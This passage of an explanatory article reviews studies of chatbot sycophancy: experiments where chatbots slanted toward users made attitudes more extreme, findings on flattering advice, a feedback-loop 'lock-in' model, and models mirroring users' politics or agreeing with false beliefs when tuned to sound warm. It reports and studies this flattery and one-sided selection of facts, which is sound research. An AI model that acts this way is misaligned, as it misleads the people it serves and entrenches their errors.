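Sharma and colleagues then slanted some of the chatbots towards or against each user's opinion.

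| Chatbot | Excess of queries favouring the user's view | Excess of essay sentences favouring it | Attitude shift towards it, on a six-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 43 points | 52 points | 0.27 |
| Balanced | 16 points | 35 points | 0.00 |
| Opposed the user | 12 points | 16 points | 0.08 |

The agreeing chatbot made people's questions much more one-sided, while the opposing chatbot barely changed them. People who used the opposing chatbot wrote more balanced essays than those who used the balanced one, but the difference was only marginally significant. People noticed the opposing chatbot's bias, but did not rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased than the balanced one. The researchers instructed a 2023 model to take these slants, so the results show the effects a slanted chatbot can have but don't measure how slanted today's products are.

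#### More extreme and more certain

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o in one of four groups. In three of them, the model had instructions to support the person's opinion on gun control, to challenge it, or to talk about cats and dogs. The fourth group discussed gun control with the model without special instructions. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and health care as topics, and included newer models.

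Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that conversations with the supportive chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The ordinary GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity. The supportive chatbot's effects were small, but they followed a single short chat about subjects on which most Americans had already heard plenty of arguments.

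The third experiment separated the effects of validation and information. Some chatbots used facts to support or challenge the user, and others did so without facts. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but only the chatbots that gave facts affected how extreme people's attitudes were. The danger to beliefs therefore came mainly from a one-sided selection of facts, which a chatbot can present in a sober tone.

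### Flattering advice that brings opponents closer

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared decisions made with and without a chatbot, whereas some experiments on flattery only compare a sycophantic chatbot with a less agreeable one. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a policy. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, then had no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

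Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who made a prediction, 82.3% had expected the chatbot to move them further apart.

Slanted advice can have this effect if people's own thinking is even more slanted. Suppose someone can think of three arguments for the view they lean towards and none against it. If a chatbot adds five arguments for and three against, the favourable share falls from 100% to 73%, so the person has a more balanced set of arguments than before. The same chat would make the set less balanced for someone who started with five arguments on each side, raising the favourable share from 50% to 56%.

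The data fit this explanation fairly well. Opponents moved closer together when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and more facts, and people also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot brought opponents together less, but they ended up no further apart than opponents who had no chat.

These findings conflict less with those of Rathje and colleagues than they first appear to. Neither study found that an ordinary chatbot makes people more extreme on average. Rathje's team saw that effect with chatbots instructed to take the user's side on gun control and similar issues, where many people already know the arguments. Most of the decisions in the other study were less familiar, so a chatbot had more to add.

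Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and newer models were no worse than older ones. Participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. The other team's participants preferred flattering chatbots, but the alternative was a chatbot that challenged them. People may like agreement up to a point and dislike fawning. Both studies used short conversations with chatbots that had no long history with the user, so neither could detect an effect that builds up over months.

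### Chatbots that argue back

A chatbot can widen a person's exposure most directly by presenting evidence against their beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had a chatbot rebut each participant's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, and found that belief weakened on average. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study among the evidence that people can design AI to persuade effectively.

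Later experiments have found similar effects in ordinary politics. In Rathje's experiments, chatbots that challenged users made their attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than those of the control group and reduced their certainty. But participants saw these chatbots as highly biased and preferred the flattering ones when given a choice.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which people resisted opposing views less when they came from a chatbot than from a person, because chatbots seemed less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading. The study also found preliminary evidence that such messages can reduce hostility towards the other side. This could matter for echo chambers in Nguyen's sense, whose members distrust outsiders but may not think of a chatbot as one. The advantage would disappear if a group's leaders taught members that AI companies were part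 of the enemy. The participants who called the challenging chatbots biased were already partway to that conclusion.

People with extreme views may be harder for chatbots to persuade. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 participants talked to chatbots that had been instructed to take a particular political standpoint and persuade them. The chatbots shifted attitudes overall. The transcripts suggest that moderates were more open to persuasion, while some people with extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. This pattern comes from reading the conversations, not from a controlled comparison, so it needs to be tested in another experiment before it can be treated as a finding.

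Who the chatbot appears to represent may also matter. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes chatbots that played a political ally or opponent and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Most participants recognised the chatbot's position, but they were more likely to miss disagreement from an ally, perhaps because the chatbots were so polite. A respectful chatbot may therefore get people to listen to a contrary opinion, though some may not notice that it disagrees with them.

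### Models that learn from people who learned from models

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that conversations with chatbots influence later ones through training. People absorb opinions from a model and repeat them, and developers train the next model on what people write and prefer. Opinions shaped by the earlier model are then used as if they were independent human opinion, and users treat the new model's agreement as independent confirmation. Popular beliefs would grow stronger with each cycle, whether or not they were true.

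Their mathematical version has one AI and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same quantity. Each person keeps making measurements of their own and also consults the AI, which in turn learns from everyone's current belief. If λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's, then the group becomes certain of a wrong answer when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

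The reason is that an error in the AI's belief reaches N − 1 people, who each give it the weight λ₂, and the AI then takes it back from each of them with the weight λ₁. The left side of the formula is therefore the factor by which the error is multiplied on each round trip. If this factor is 0.9, the error shrinks to about a third of its original strength in ten trips. If it is 1.1, the error grows to 2.6 times its original strength, and new measurements can't correct it fast enough.

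With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Whether a chatbot with a billion users crosses it depends on how λ₁ changes with the number of users. A model that averaged its users would give each one a weight of 1/(N − 1). The left side would then equal λ₂, and errors would grow only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give each member of a group less weight as the group grows, and that fact-checking and other independent evidence counteract the loop.

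#### Simulation and observation

They also simulated the loop with 100 artificial believers, who started with varied opinions on four questions from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, an "authority" summarised everyone's beliefs, and the believers revised their own after consulting it. Opinions on all four questions converged near one extreme or the other. The same small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played the authority and every believer, and its instructions specified how much each believer trusted the authority. The result shows that the loop can work as described, but it is poor evidence that people would behave this way.

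The observational evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. The researchers measured the variety of ideas in users' own messages, mainly on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. Among the most active users, estimates for six measures of variety all showed a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

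Qiu and colleagues do not know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. An update could change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they believe. If the loop were already powerful, the models' own claims should also be getting more uniform. Wright's team instead found that claims became more varied in most model families up to 2025. The loop is a plausible danger, but nobody has yet observed it narrowing a population's beliefs.

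A smaller loop could form between one user and a flattering chatbot. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a delusion. The user has a hunch, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users who expect flattery allow for it and still learn something. In their experiment, the choices of people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those of less frequent users, which suggests that experience helps.

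### Memory, design and the number of providers

A model can tailor its agreement to a user only if it can infer the user's views. Memory makes this easier, since a remark made last month about a union meeting can influence an answer about wages today. Penn State researchers found that models mirrored users' political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT that repeats its main analysis with Grok, also documents chatbots adopting their users' political framing.

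Switching memory off would make answers more uniform again, but it would not remove flattery, because a chatbot can infer from a single loaded question what the user wants to hear. Memory could also widen exposure, since a chatbot that knew which arguments a person had already seen could supply new ones.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on average preferences favours the majority over everyone else. If 60% of raters prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer carefully qualified ones, the model will learn to be blunt with everyone. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation risks creating filter bubbles and proposes limiting it with rules that apply to all users. A sensible limit would be to personalise the length and difficulty of an answer but not its choice of evidence, since it was one-sided facts that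 made attitudes more extreme in Rathje's experiments.

Tone can also cause harm. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models its researchers had trained to sound warmer were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, and that their error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice. A company that makes its chatbot friendlier to please customers may therefore unintentionally make it more sycophantic.

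Such decisions have wide effects because a few companies supply most people's chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann put ChatGPT alone at a billion weekly users by 2026. One company can make the answers a billion people receive more flattering or more cautious in a single update. Hedrih mentions that concern about sycophancy grew after a company had to withdraw a version of a popular model.

More providers would help only if their models gave different answers. Suppose three companies have equal shares of users, and each model always gives the same answer to the same question. If the models never agree with each other, the effective number of answers is 3. If any two models agree on 80% of questions, the chance that two random users get the same answer is 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.8) = 0.87, and the effective number is only 1.15.

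*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues for variety among models. But even if the three models disagreed about everything, someone who used only one would still get one answer. They would encounter the other answers only by trying another chatbot or talking to people who use one.
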